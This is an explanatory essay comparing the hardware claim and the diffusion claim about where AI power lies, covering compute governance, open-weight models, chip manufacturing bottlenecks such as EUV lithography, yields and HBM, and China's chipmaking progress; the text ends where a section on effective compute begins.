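# Does AI power rest on hardware and manufacturing, or on knowledge that spreads?

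## What do the two claims say, and what counts as AI power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on physical equipment, chiefly the specialised chips that do the arithmetic and the data centres that house them. It also depends on information: research ideas, computer code, data and finished models. Analysts disagree about which gives a country or company lasting power. Some argue that power belongs to whoever can make and run advanced chips, because chips can't be copied the way files can. Others argue that ideas and models spread so fast that no lead in hardware lasts long.

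The two sorts of ingredient move at different speeds. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the files of its model Kimi K3, which take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Anyone with a connection of one gigabit per second can copy them in about three and a half hours. That same month C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new chip technology, building the capacity and reaching full production takes five to seven years. He added, "There are no shortcuts." Focus Taiwan reported an earlier estimate by Wei that even a company that already has the technology needs two to three years to build a factory and another one or two to reach mass production.

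These files hold a model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. Today's leading models are neural networks, programs with a very large number of weights. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives a total of 2.8 trillion. In *training*, chips process enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Both use *compute*, or computing power, which analysts count in arithmetic operations or in chips. Training a model at the *frontier*, meaning among the most capable at the time, is one enormous job, while inference is a small job repeated with every request.

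A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the answers. A company with an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own infrastructure, as Leung (2026) explains in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Even without the weights, a developer who collects enough of a closed model's answers can reproduce some of its skill through *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one.

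### The hardware claim

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) provide the most careful basis for the hardware claim in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, examined what a government can control in order to steer AI. They start from three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute) and the skilled people who combine them. They argue that compute is the easiest of these to control and give four properties to explain why.

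The hardware is detectable because a large AI system needs tens of thousands of chips, in a building that may cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households. The building costs up to several billion dollars, and getting permits and electricity for it is complicated. Sastry and colleagues admit that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that an inspector who finds one still does not know which models run there.

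Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can keep other people from using them. To use a chip, someone must own it or rent time on it from the owner, who can disconnect it at any time. A hacker may steal some computing time but loses access once the owner notices.

An inspector can count chips, and each chip has measurable specifications such as operations per second, memory, and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and mean different things in different fields.

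Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. A few firms dominate chip design, the machines that print the finest circuits, and fabrication, and at some steps there is only one firm. This concentration supports the other three properties because it gives a government fewer places to watch and fewer companies to instruct.

Data and algorithms lack most of this because of the "copy problem", a term Sastry and colleagues borrow. Once somebody has downloaded a research paper, they can pass it on at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Governments can fall back on patents, contracts and criminal law, but these work imperfectly, especially across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, has a finite throughput, so the computing power one user is using isn't available to anyone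 else.

This is an argument about what governments can regulate. To be an argument about power, it also needs the premise, which Sastry and colleagues defend, that the most capable models need a great deal of compute. If something is both necessary and easy to withhold, whoever can withhold it has power over everyone who needs it. Both conditions must hold, because a monopoly gives no such power over rivals who can do without the product.

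Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, fully accepts the hardware claim. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure*, argues that the United States will stay dominant in AI as long as it controls the underlying infrastructure, even though Chinese developers have produced brilliant and cheap models. Capri counts as infrastructure the processors that train frontier models (Nvidia has roughly 85 per cent of that market), the American cloud companies, their data centres abroad, and the undersea cables that connect them. In 2020, for instance, US regulators blocked the Hong Kong leg of a Pacific cable backed by Google and Meta, which left about 13,000 kilometres of cable unused on the seabed.

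One of Capri's main supports for this wider version is CUDA, the Nvidia software in which most AI developers work. Developers stay with CUDA because it is hard to switch to something else, which is a different obstacle from the difficulty of building a factory. American companies also do not make most of the hardware. Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan and on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Capri acknowledges this, and answers that Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to use their position as a weapon because they want to keep their earnings. That may well be right, but it is a forecast about how two governments will behave, not a claim about the properties of chips. "Whoever controls the hardware" could mean the firm that makes it, the firm that designs it, or the state whose laws reach both.

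### The diffusion claim

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the assumptions behind most existing AI governance the "Big Compute" paradigm. Kembery's alternative is a "Proliferation" paradigm, in which models become smaller, more decentralised and easier to train undetected. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a similar outlook in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue against *nonproliferation*, by which they mean any policy that tries to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences or a ban on open weights.

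They think such policies are "infeasible to enforce" because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, with many organisations publishing their code, data and training methods in full. The remaining barrier, they argue, is the cost of training, which states and rich companies can afford. That cost also keeps falling because of cheaper hardware and *algorithmic progress* (better methods that reach the same performance with less compute). A government that watches large data centres today would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller ones over time.

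Both camps discuss the comparison with nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues liken compute to uranium, whose scarcity makes it possible to control those weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, accept that chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium and that very few firms can make the best ones, but they argue that this situation will not last. Smugglers get chips through, Chinese firms have every incentive to learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number anyone needs. Export controls therefore give the country that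 imposes them limited time, and the useful question is how it uses that time.

One company makes most of the advanced chips, so the claim that there is no physical bottleneck seems wrong. The better objection is that the bottleneck does not stay the same size. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy analyst Helen Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner argues that something similar happens with AI, where the first model to reach any given level of capability is extremely expensive and the cost of reproducing it then drops quickly.

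So limiting the spread of a capability only delays it. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model can first do something dangerous and when nearly anybody's model can. A government can lengthen the buffer a little, for example by delaying open releases, and should use the time to build defences such as better security for power grids or screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Toner is writing about terrorists and criminals, and expressly leaves aside the contest between great powers. Toner concedes a good deal to the hardware side on that contest, writing that chip controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier training cluster.

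The diffusion claim is about the spread of the ability to build or obtain AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor also use "diffusion" in another sense. In most of *AI as Normal Technology*, it means the adoption of AI by firms, hospitals and public agencies, which they expect to take decades. The two ideas are compatible, because the ability to build or obtain a model can reach another country in months while organizations there take years to change how they work.

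### Likely to spread, or bound to?

Critics accuse arguments of this kind of *technological determinism*, the view that technologies develop and spread by their own logic, largely regardless of what states choose. Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism early in their 2025 essay, which seems at odds with their claim that nobody can enforce nonproliferation. But determinism about the spread of a technology can be strong or weak. The strong form holds that no effort could stop the spread, and the weak form that spread is likely unless somebody makes a major effort to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the language of the strong form ("infeasible"), but their reasons fit the weak form. They say prevention would require unprecedented international coordination and increasingly draconian measures. A state might conceivably do this, but they think a free society should not.

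Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has offered a mechanism for the weak form. An old objection to determinism is that technology makes things possible but forces nobody to do them. Dafoe replied in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition does the forcing. When one group gains an advantage by adopting a technology, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This doesn't require machines to have a will of their own. The mechanism explains why every state would want a powerful technology, but it leaves open whether every state can get it, which the hardware side doubts.

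The two forms also need different evidence. A single technology that governments held back for generations would disprove the strong form but not the weak one, for which the question would become what the restraint required. For nuclear weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor list an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and, at times, military confrontation.

### Why the two sides are talking about different goods

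This debate rests on a distinction from economics. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), a paper on why economies grow, sorts goods by two attributes. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it prevents another's, and *non-rival* if any number of people can use it at once without interfering with each other. A good is *excludable* if its owner can stop others from using it. Rivalry depends on the good itself, while excludability also depends on the law and on how well the owner can keep a secret.

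Romer's example is a computer disk drive. Suppose engineers spend 10,000 hours on the design, after which a factory with 100 workers turns out 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need a second design. Write *A* for the non-rival inputs, *X* for the rival ones and *F* for the output they yield together. Then, for any multiple λ,

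F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

Multiply the rival inputs by λ, leave the design alone, and output also grows by λ.

The formula applies fairly well to AI. Let *A* be a model's weights and the methods for running it, and let *X* be chips, electricity and staff. A follower who copies the weights gets all of *A* at once but none of *X*. If that follower has a tenth of the leader's rival inputs, λ is one tenth, and the same model does a tenth of the work. When somebody publishes a better method, everyone's *A* improves equally, but the gain in output is proportional to *X*, so an actor with ten times the hardware gains ten times as much from the same idea. Romer's equation is an idealisation, and a thousand copies of a model may be worth less than a thousand times one copy. Still, the owners of the most chips stay ahead in output even when ideas spread to everyone, so the spread of ideas is not simply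 the opposite of power through hardware.

People can still be excluded from a non-rival good. The weights of a closed model are non-rival, but the company can exclude outsiders for as long as its security holds. Even Kimi K3 has restrictions. According to Willison, its licence requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and avoids the term "open source". A court may enforce such a licence, but the files will run for anyone who has the hardware. In Romer's terms, the diffusion claim is that secrecy and law are weak ways to exclude people from a non-rival good. The hardware claim is that excluding people from chips depends much less on secrecy or law, because chips are rival.

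Skill falls between the two. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, such as an experienced engineer's sense of why a production line has started making faulty chips. It is more like the ability to add, as Romer describes it, than like a design, because it stays in particular people's heads and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

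### Three senses of power

"Power" has covered several things so far, and a good part of the dispute comes from sliding between them. An actor can have power in AI in any of these senses:

1. It has a capability first, before anyone else does.
2. It has the capability at all, however late and in however few copies.
3. It can use the capability in quantity, for millions of people or in thousands of copies at once.

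Writers on both sides have noticed the difference between the first two. Toner separates "frontier targets", where a policy aims at whatever model is best at the moment, from "fixed-capability targets", where it aims at one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, in any model that has it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), writing from the hardware side in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, make nearly the same distinction between relative and absolute capability. They concede that rising efficiency makes any fixed level of capability cheaper and easier to reach. But they argue that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, a small number of actors will probably develop the best ones. Toner and Heim's group are usually thought to be on opposite sides, but they hardly disagree on this point.

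The third sense gets less attention. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a trained model might need only a few dozen chips, whereas serving a popular model to thousands of users needs thousands. A single copy is enough for some purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can do harm without the slow work of reorganising a company around AI. Raising the output of a whole economy requires many copies, as well as organisations that know how to use them. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even the oldest and crudest bomb changes a country's standing, so having one matters most, while AI becomes gradually more valuable as it performs better.

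Kimi K3 shows how both claims can be true of the same model. Its publication made a 2.8-trillion-parameter system available to anyone with enough hardware to run it, on either side of any export control, so the diffusion claim is correct about access. Yet most people who want to use the model will pay somebody else to run it. When Willison wrote about the release, seven providers were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Suppose two governments download the files on the same afternoon, one with a hundred suitable chips and the other with a hundred thousand. Both gain the capability at the same time, but the second can get roughly a thousand times as much work out of it each day. The first can catch up only by getting more chips or by finding a way to do the same work with fewer.

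## Why is advanced chipmaking so hard to copy?

Making AI chips takes half a dozen industries, and no country, including the United States, is at the frontier in all of them.

A chip begins as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, spend years laying out billions of *transistors*, the microscopic switches that do the arithmetic. The finished design is a set of files that are as easy to copy as a model's weights, but a thief gains little from them without a factory that can make the chip.

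The factory, or *fab*, starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, the *photoresist*. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist, a developer washes part of it away, and an etching machine cuts into the film where no photoresist remains. An advanced chip has dozens of layers and takes more than a thousand steps and about three months to make. Afterwards a saw cuts the wafer into *dies*, and a packaging plant joins the dies to memory and wiring. People call both the die and the finished package a "chip".

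Advanced chipmaking is hard to copy in large part because it takes so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruined just one die in a thousand, the fab would lose almost two thirds of its output.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers can't easily use light to print lines much finer than its wavelength. For decades the best lithography machines used deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, and almost all of their unusual features result from using such a short wavelength.

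To make the light, the machine drops beads of molten tin through a chamber and fires lasers at them 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The plasma emits light at the right wavelength, and a curved mirror gathers it into a beam.

Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Air absorbs it too, so the whole light path has to be in a vacuum. The mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even the best of these mirrors reflects only about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it, so about 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. This loss is why engineers worry so much about the power of the light source.

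The *mask*, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer at several times its final size, is itself a mirror. Light bounces off the mask, then off more mirrors that shrink the image onto the wafer, where the light changes the photoresist. The mask and wafer slide in opposite directions while a thin strip of light sweeps across them. When the wafer returns for its next layer, the machine must align the new pattern with the old one to within a nanometre or two.

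Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV lithography machines, for around 250 million dollars each. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001 and that commercial chips followed only in 2019, after billions of euros of research. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led the lithography business, gave up on EUV during that time. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped ASML by buying shares in 2012 and paying for part of the research, and in 2013 ASML took over Cymer, the Californian firm developing the light source. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, each of which takes months to make. A rival would have to match all these suppliers and then find a chipmaker willing to risk a production line worth billions on an unproven machine.

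Even with a perfect copy of an EUV machine, a fab would still need mask blanks with hardly any flaws, protective membranes that survive the light, instruments that find defects buried in a mask, and new photoresists, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an analysis of China's chip industry in the journal *American Affairs*. Photoresists are difficult because each EUV photon carries about fourteen times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same amount of energy arrives in far fewer photons, and some spots get too few by chance. Writing the masks also requires electron-beam machines, which come mostly from two suppliers, IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and NuFlare in Japan. *Innovation under Pressure* finds no public evidence that a Chinese company has an equivalent proven in production.

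### Drawing finer lines with older machines

No customer in China has ever received an EUV machine, ASML told Reuters. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, instead stretches the DUV machines it bought from ASML. The best of these are *immersion* machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. With a single exposure they print chips of the 28-nanometre class, and with repeated exposures a fab can push them to the 7-nanometre class, as ChinaTechNews.com explained in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). (These generation names no longer measure any actual part of a chip. A smaller number means denser transistors.)

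The technique, called *multipatterning*, produces patterns too dense to print in a single exposure. The fab splits the pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, etching in between, so that the second set of lines falls in the gaps left by the first. In a variant, the fab prints guide lines, deposits a film along their sides, and removes the guides, leaving two lines for each guide. Doing this twice gives four lines per guide. The variant saves exposures but adds deposition and etching, and usually requires a further exposure to cut the lines where they should end.

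If ten critical layers each need three DUV exposures instead of one EUV exposure, the wafer goes through the lithography machine thirty times instead of ten, so the fab needs about three times as many machine-hours for those layers. Each extra pass is also another chance to misalign something or let in a particle. If each pass ruins 1 per cent of the dies, ten passes leave 90 per cent intact and thirty leave 74 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the real figures vary by layer, but the losses compound in this way.

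Chipmakers can still produce 7-nanometre chips without EUV. TSMC made its first generation of them with DUV machines in 2018. Intel relied on heavy multipatterning for what it called its 10-nanometre generation and fell years behind schedule. SMIC has taken the method further than expected, but according to the research group Epoch AI, its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030, because each further step with DUV requires more complicated multipatterning.

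### Why big dies fail

*Yield* is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Dust, misalignment and chemical accidents scatter defects over the wafer, and a single one in the wrong place can spoil a die. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a die of area *A* will have *A* × *D* defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D).

AI processors are among the largest dies anyone makes. A fab with 0.1 defects per square centimetre gets a yield of about 45 per cent on a die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre the yield drops to about 2 per cent, so a fab with five times the defects gets less than a twentieth as many good dies. Halving the die to 4 square centimetres raises that yield to about 13 per cent.

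Huawei did much the same. Its leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the two dies to about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, which is plausible given the formula. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die would raise the yield only from 51 to 67 per cent, which might not justify a redesign. At 0.5, the yield would rise from under 4 to over 13 per cent. A wafer also has room for about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so at that defect density it would produce around six times as many good ones. However, each package holds 40 per cent less logic silicon.

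The formula also helps reconcile published yield figures, which seem to contradict each other. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that SMIC's yields at 7 nanometres are below 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for TSMC. *Innovation under Pressure* relays a much lower figure for the Ascend chips, fewer than ten good dies out of about sixty on a wafer. Neither figure is official, but both could be right, because larger dies have lower yields at the same defect density. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of one square centimetre would yield 74 per cent, while one of Huawei's old dies, at 6.65 square centimetres, would yield 14 per cent.

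Chipmakers can sell a larger share of their dies than the simple formula suggests, for two reasons. Defects tend to cluster, so several often ruin one die and spare its neighbours. Designers also plan for salvage, while the formula counts only flawless dies. The full H100 die has 144 identical processing blocks, but Nvidia's main version uses only 132, so a die with a few dead blocks can still be sold. Salvage narrows the gap between a good fab and a bad one, but it can't help much when a typical die has three or four defects and one of them hits something the whole die depends on.

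### Feeding the processor

A processor's output also depends on how fast it can get data from memory. Language models write in *tokens*, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and to produce each one the chip has to read through the weights the model is using. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which can move 4 terabytes a second between memory and processor, can read them 40 times a second. That limits it to 40 tokens a second for one user, however fast it can multiply. Nvidia's B300, with 8 terabytes a second, could reach 80. Operators can raise the total by serving many users with each pass through the weights, but the chip also has to read separate data for each user's conversation.

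This rate, the *memory bandwidth*, matters less when a model reads a prompt than when it writes an answer, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together. Huawei therefore makes a separate chip for each task. The 950PR, for reading prompts, uses a cheaper kind of memory found in phones and moves only 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which writes answers.

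High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies. The maker thins the dies, drills thousands of microscopic holes through each one, fills the holes with metal to carry signals, and bonds the dies on top of each other. Then it has to test the stack and make sure that heat can escape. The yields of the layers multiply. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 98 per cent chance of surviving, 78 per cent of the stacks work, but at 95 per cent only 54 per cent do. A company with slightly worse memory dies and slightly worse bonding therefore ends up with far fewer stacks to sell. For this reason, *Innovation under Pressure* warns against estimates that only count factory capacity.

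SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in advanced AI chips. China's best hope of making its own is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which is expanding quickly from a small base. According to SemiAnalysis, a consultancy whose figures Epoch AI uses, CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 during 2026. Its products are still about two generations behind.

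Packaging connects the processor dies and the HBM. Lithography machines can't expose a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one package place several dies side by side. The dies and the HBM sit on an *interposer*, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, because a circuit board can't fit so many connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two very large dies and eight stacks of memory this way. TSMC plans packages that hold 14 times the area of the largest possible die by 2028, up from 5.5 times in 2026.

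Packaging is also Huawei's main route to better chips this decade, since SMIC's next process increases transistor density by only about 20 per cent. It's risky because a failure at this late stage wastes every good die and memory stack already in the package, which makes mistakes more expensive in larger packages.

### Electricity

AI chips need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need 100 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking or the other parts of the servers. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. The global share is modest, but the demand is a problem because it is concentrated in a few places. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere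 else, the local utility warned in 2024 that the largest new ones might wait up to seven years for a connection.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50. China has also been building coal plants, batteries and long transmission lines, which can help keep data centres running when solar and wind output falls short.

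Cheap and plentiful power makes up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the B200 does about twice as many operations per joule as Huawei's 910C, so a Chinese operator needs about twice the electricity for the same work. In a country with power to spare, this mainly means a higher bill. But extra electricity can't replace a chip that SMIC couldn't make. Electricity is a physical limit, but no single company or country controls the supply. Many firms sell turbines, solar panels and transformers, and none of them depends on Zeiss for mirrors. A government that can issue permits and raise money can fix a power shortage with existing technology, though it may take much of a decade.

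### Who holds which part

| Stage | Leading companies | Home countries | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei and many smaller firms, with weaker chips |
| Lithography | ASML, with Zeiss optics | Netherlands, Germany | An EUV prototype and the first home-made immersion DUV machines |
| EUV mask writing | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare | Austria, Japan | No supplier with a machine proven in production |
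| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | AMEC and Naura, in volume use |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, at about half the transistor density |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, about two generations behind |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Growing, but unproven at the sizes Huawei plans |

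ASML has the whole market for EUV machines and, according to ChinaTechNews.com, 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion DUV machines. TSMC took about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, while Samsung, in second place, took around 7 per cent.

No government can run this supply chain alone. The United States has the most influence over it, partly because machines made elsewhere contain American parts, such as the light source ASML acquired when it bought Cymer. But a coalition of countries holds this hardware power, which would shrink if the coalition broke up.

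Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford surveyed in 2025 where the largest public cloud companies offer AI chips, and found them in a little over thirty countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than nine tenths of these facilities. The researchers distinguish three meanings of "sovereignty" over compute. A government might mean that the data centre stands on its territory, that a domestic company owns it, or that the chips come from a supplier it can rely on. Plenty of rich countries have only the first, with data centres run by an American company and full of Nvidia processors. The survey leaves out private and government-owned machines, so a country missing from it may still have some AI chips. Still, about 160 countries would have to rent chips from abroad, where the owner can switch them off.

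### Is the factory's advantage not knowledge too?

Tin and silicon are common and cheap, but ASML and TSMC have know-how that others lack. A defender of the diffusion claim can fairly say that the whole case for hardware therefore rests on knowledge, and ask why this knowledge wouldn't spread as other knowledge does.

Liang Mong-song's career is one test of whether chipmaking knowledge moves with people. Liang, a senior researcher at TSMC, left the company in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's highest court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. Samsung had already begun mass production of 14-nanometre chips early in 2015, ahead of TSMC's comparable process. In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, which was producing 14-nanometre chips in volume in 2019 and 7-nanometre chips by 2022. Liang tried to resign in 2020 but ended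 up staying. The resignation letter, which leaked that December, said that work on 5- and 3-nanometre chips was under way but that SMIC was still waiting for EUV machines.

One person can bring a great deal of tacit knowledge to a new company, at least if it already has thousands of capable engineers and plenty of money. A single career can't prove this, because Samsung might have done well anyway. But the same person got Samsung to the frontier and another company to a point well short of it, and the most obvious difference is that Samsung could buy the machines.

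Buying the right machines isn't enough to match TSMC. Samsung and Intel have bought the same EUV equipment for years, but both have struggled with yields on their newest processes, and most designers of advanced AI chips still go to TSMC. Part of TSMC's advantage is its knowledge of how to run its factories, which doesn't come with the machines it buys from ASML. That knowledge is probably spread across thousands of people, each of whom knows how to deal with a few of the things that go wrong. This would explain why a competitor that hires one star or one team closes only part of the gap.

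Trade-secret cases also suggest that advanced chipmaking is hard to copy. TSMC sued SMIC in 2003 and again in 2006 for taking its process secrets. SMIC settled the first case for $175 million in 2005 and the second for $200 million plus a stake in the company in 2009. The lawsuits didn't prevent or undo the copying, yet SMIC remained years behind. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer. The engineer declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, still operates in Beijing with the Chinese government's support. Courts therefore protect secrets about as weakly as the diffusion side believes. Chipmakers are protected because stolen documents contain only the know-how that somebody wrote down.

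The best evidence that chipmaking knowledge spreads comes from etching and deposition equipment. Chinese fabs once had little reason to try domestic tools, because American and Japanese ones were better. After American export controls took that choice away, two Chinese toolmakers, AMEC and Naura, replaced the American suppliers at several large fabs. *Innovation under Pressure* argues that this gave them experience in real production, the one thing they had lacked. AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024. An industry insider quoted in the paper calls the switch to domestic tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". Chinese engineers acquired the tacit part of the knowledge by running the machines and fixing them when they failed, not through leaks, and anybody with enough customers can do the same.

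### China's lithography machines

Lithography is the hardest part to copy. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with components from older ASML machines and parts bought second-hand through intermediaries. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main weakness was the optics, because the team could not get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

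The project is a deliberate attempt to produce tacit knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of lithography machines. A camera over each desk records their work, and those who succeed receive a bonus. Reuters's sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

*Innovation under Pressure* calls media reports on this part of the industry not wholly reliable, and says that industry observers have seen no independent proof of the EUV light. According to its analysis, a DUV machine can supply stages, wafer handling and software for an EUV machine, but nothing for the light path, because DUV machines use lenses and EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum. Nobody in China has a spare EUV machine to take apart. On this account, the ASML veterans can contribute experience in getting the whole system to work together, so that a flicker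 in the light source or a slightly dirty mirror doesn't cause misaligned layers.

China is further along with DUV. In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, began producing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com treated the news as an embarrassment for the group, which seems premature, since five machines a year is not commercial scale when ASML makes 130, a comparison from James (2026), *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that a fab needs yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, and the new machines still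 need testing on all of these. The leading Chinese machine also has projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which maintains that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting.

In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with 90 per cent domestic components and an output of just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's sources reached 250 watts, the level chipmakers had asked for, in 2017, and the company is now working towards 1,000, according to *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026). A weaker source slows the machine because each exposure takes longer. Langdao Silex expects to need three to five years to turn its prototype into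 a product. The experts consulted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. China had announced a DUV machine some years earlier, but one of the experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

Forecasts for Chinese EUV chipmaking range from 2027, the most optimistic scenario in *Innovation under Pressure*, to the late 2030s. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's position to ASML's fifteen years before its machines produced commercial chips. China should need less time. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that commercial EUV already exists, so Chinese engineers "aren't starting from zero". They know that tin plasma works and which approaches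 failed, and some of them have built such machines before. The first working chips could come around 2030, but that isn't likely enough to plan on. Even then, China would have one machine or a few, while TSMC would have well over a hundred and a decade's practice running them.

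## How much of AI's progress comes from more compute, and how much from better ideas?

A country that can't get enough advanced chips can still train better models if its researchers learn to do more with the chips they have. How much this can help depends partly on how much of AI's progress so far has come from better ideas rather than more compute, and researchers disagree widely about that.

### Effective compute

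Suppose a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the arithmetic. A developer who spends the same amount as before now gets a model that would have needed three times the compute under the old method. Researchers describe this as a tripling of *effective compute*, which they define as

E = C × A,

where *C* is physical training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the methods, relative to some starting year.

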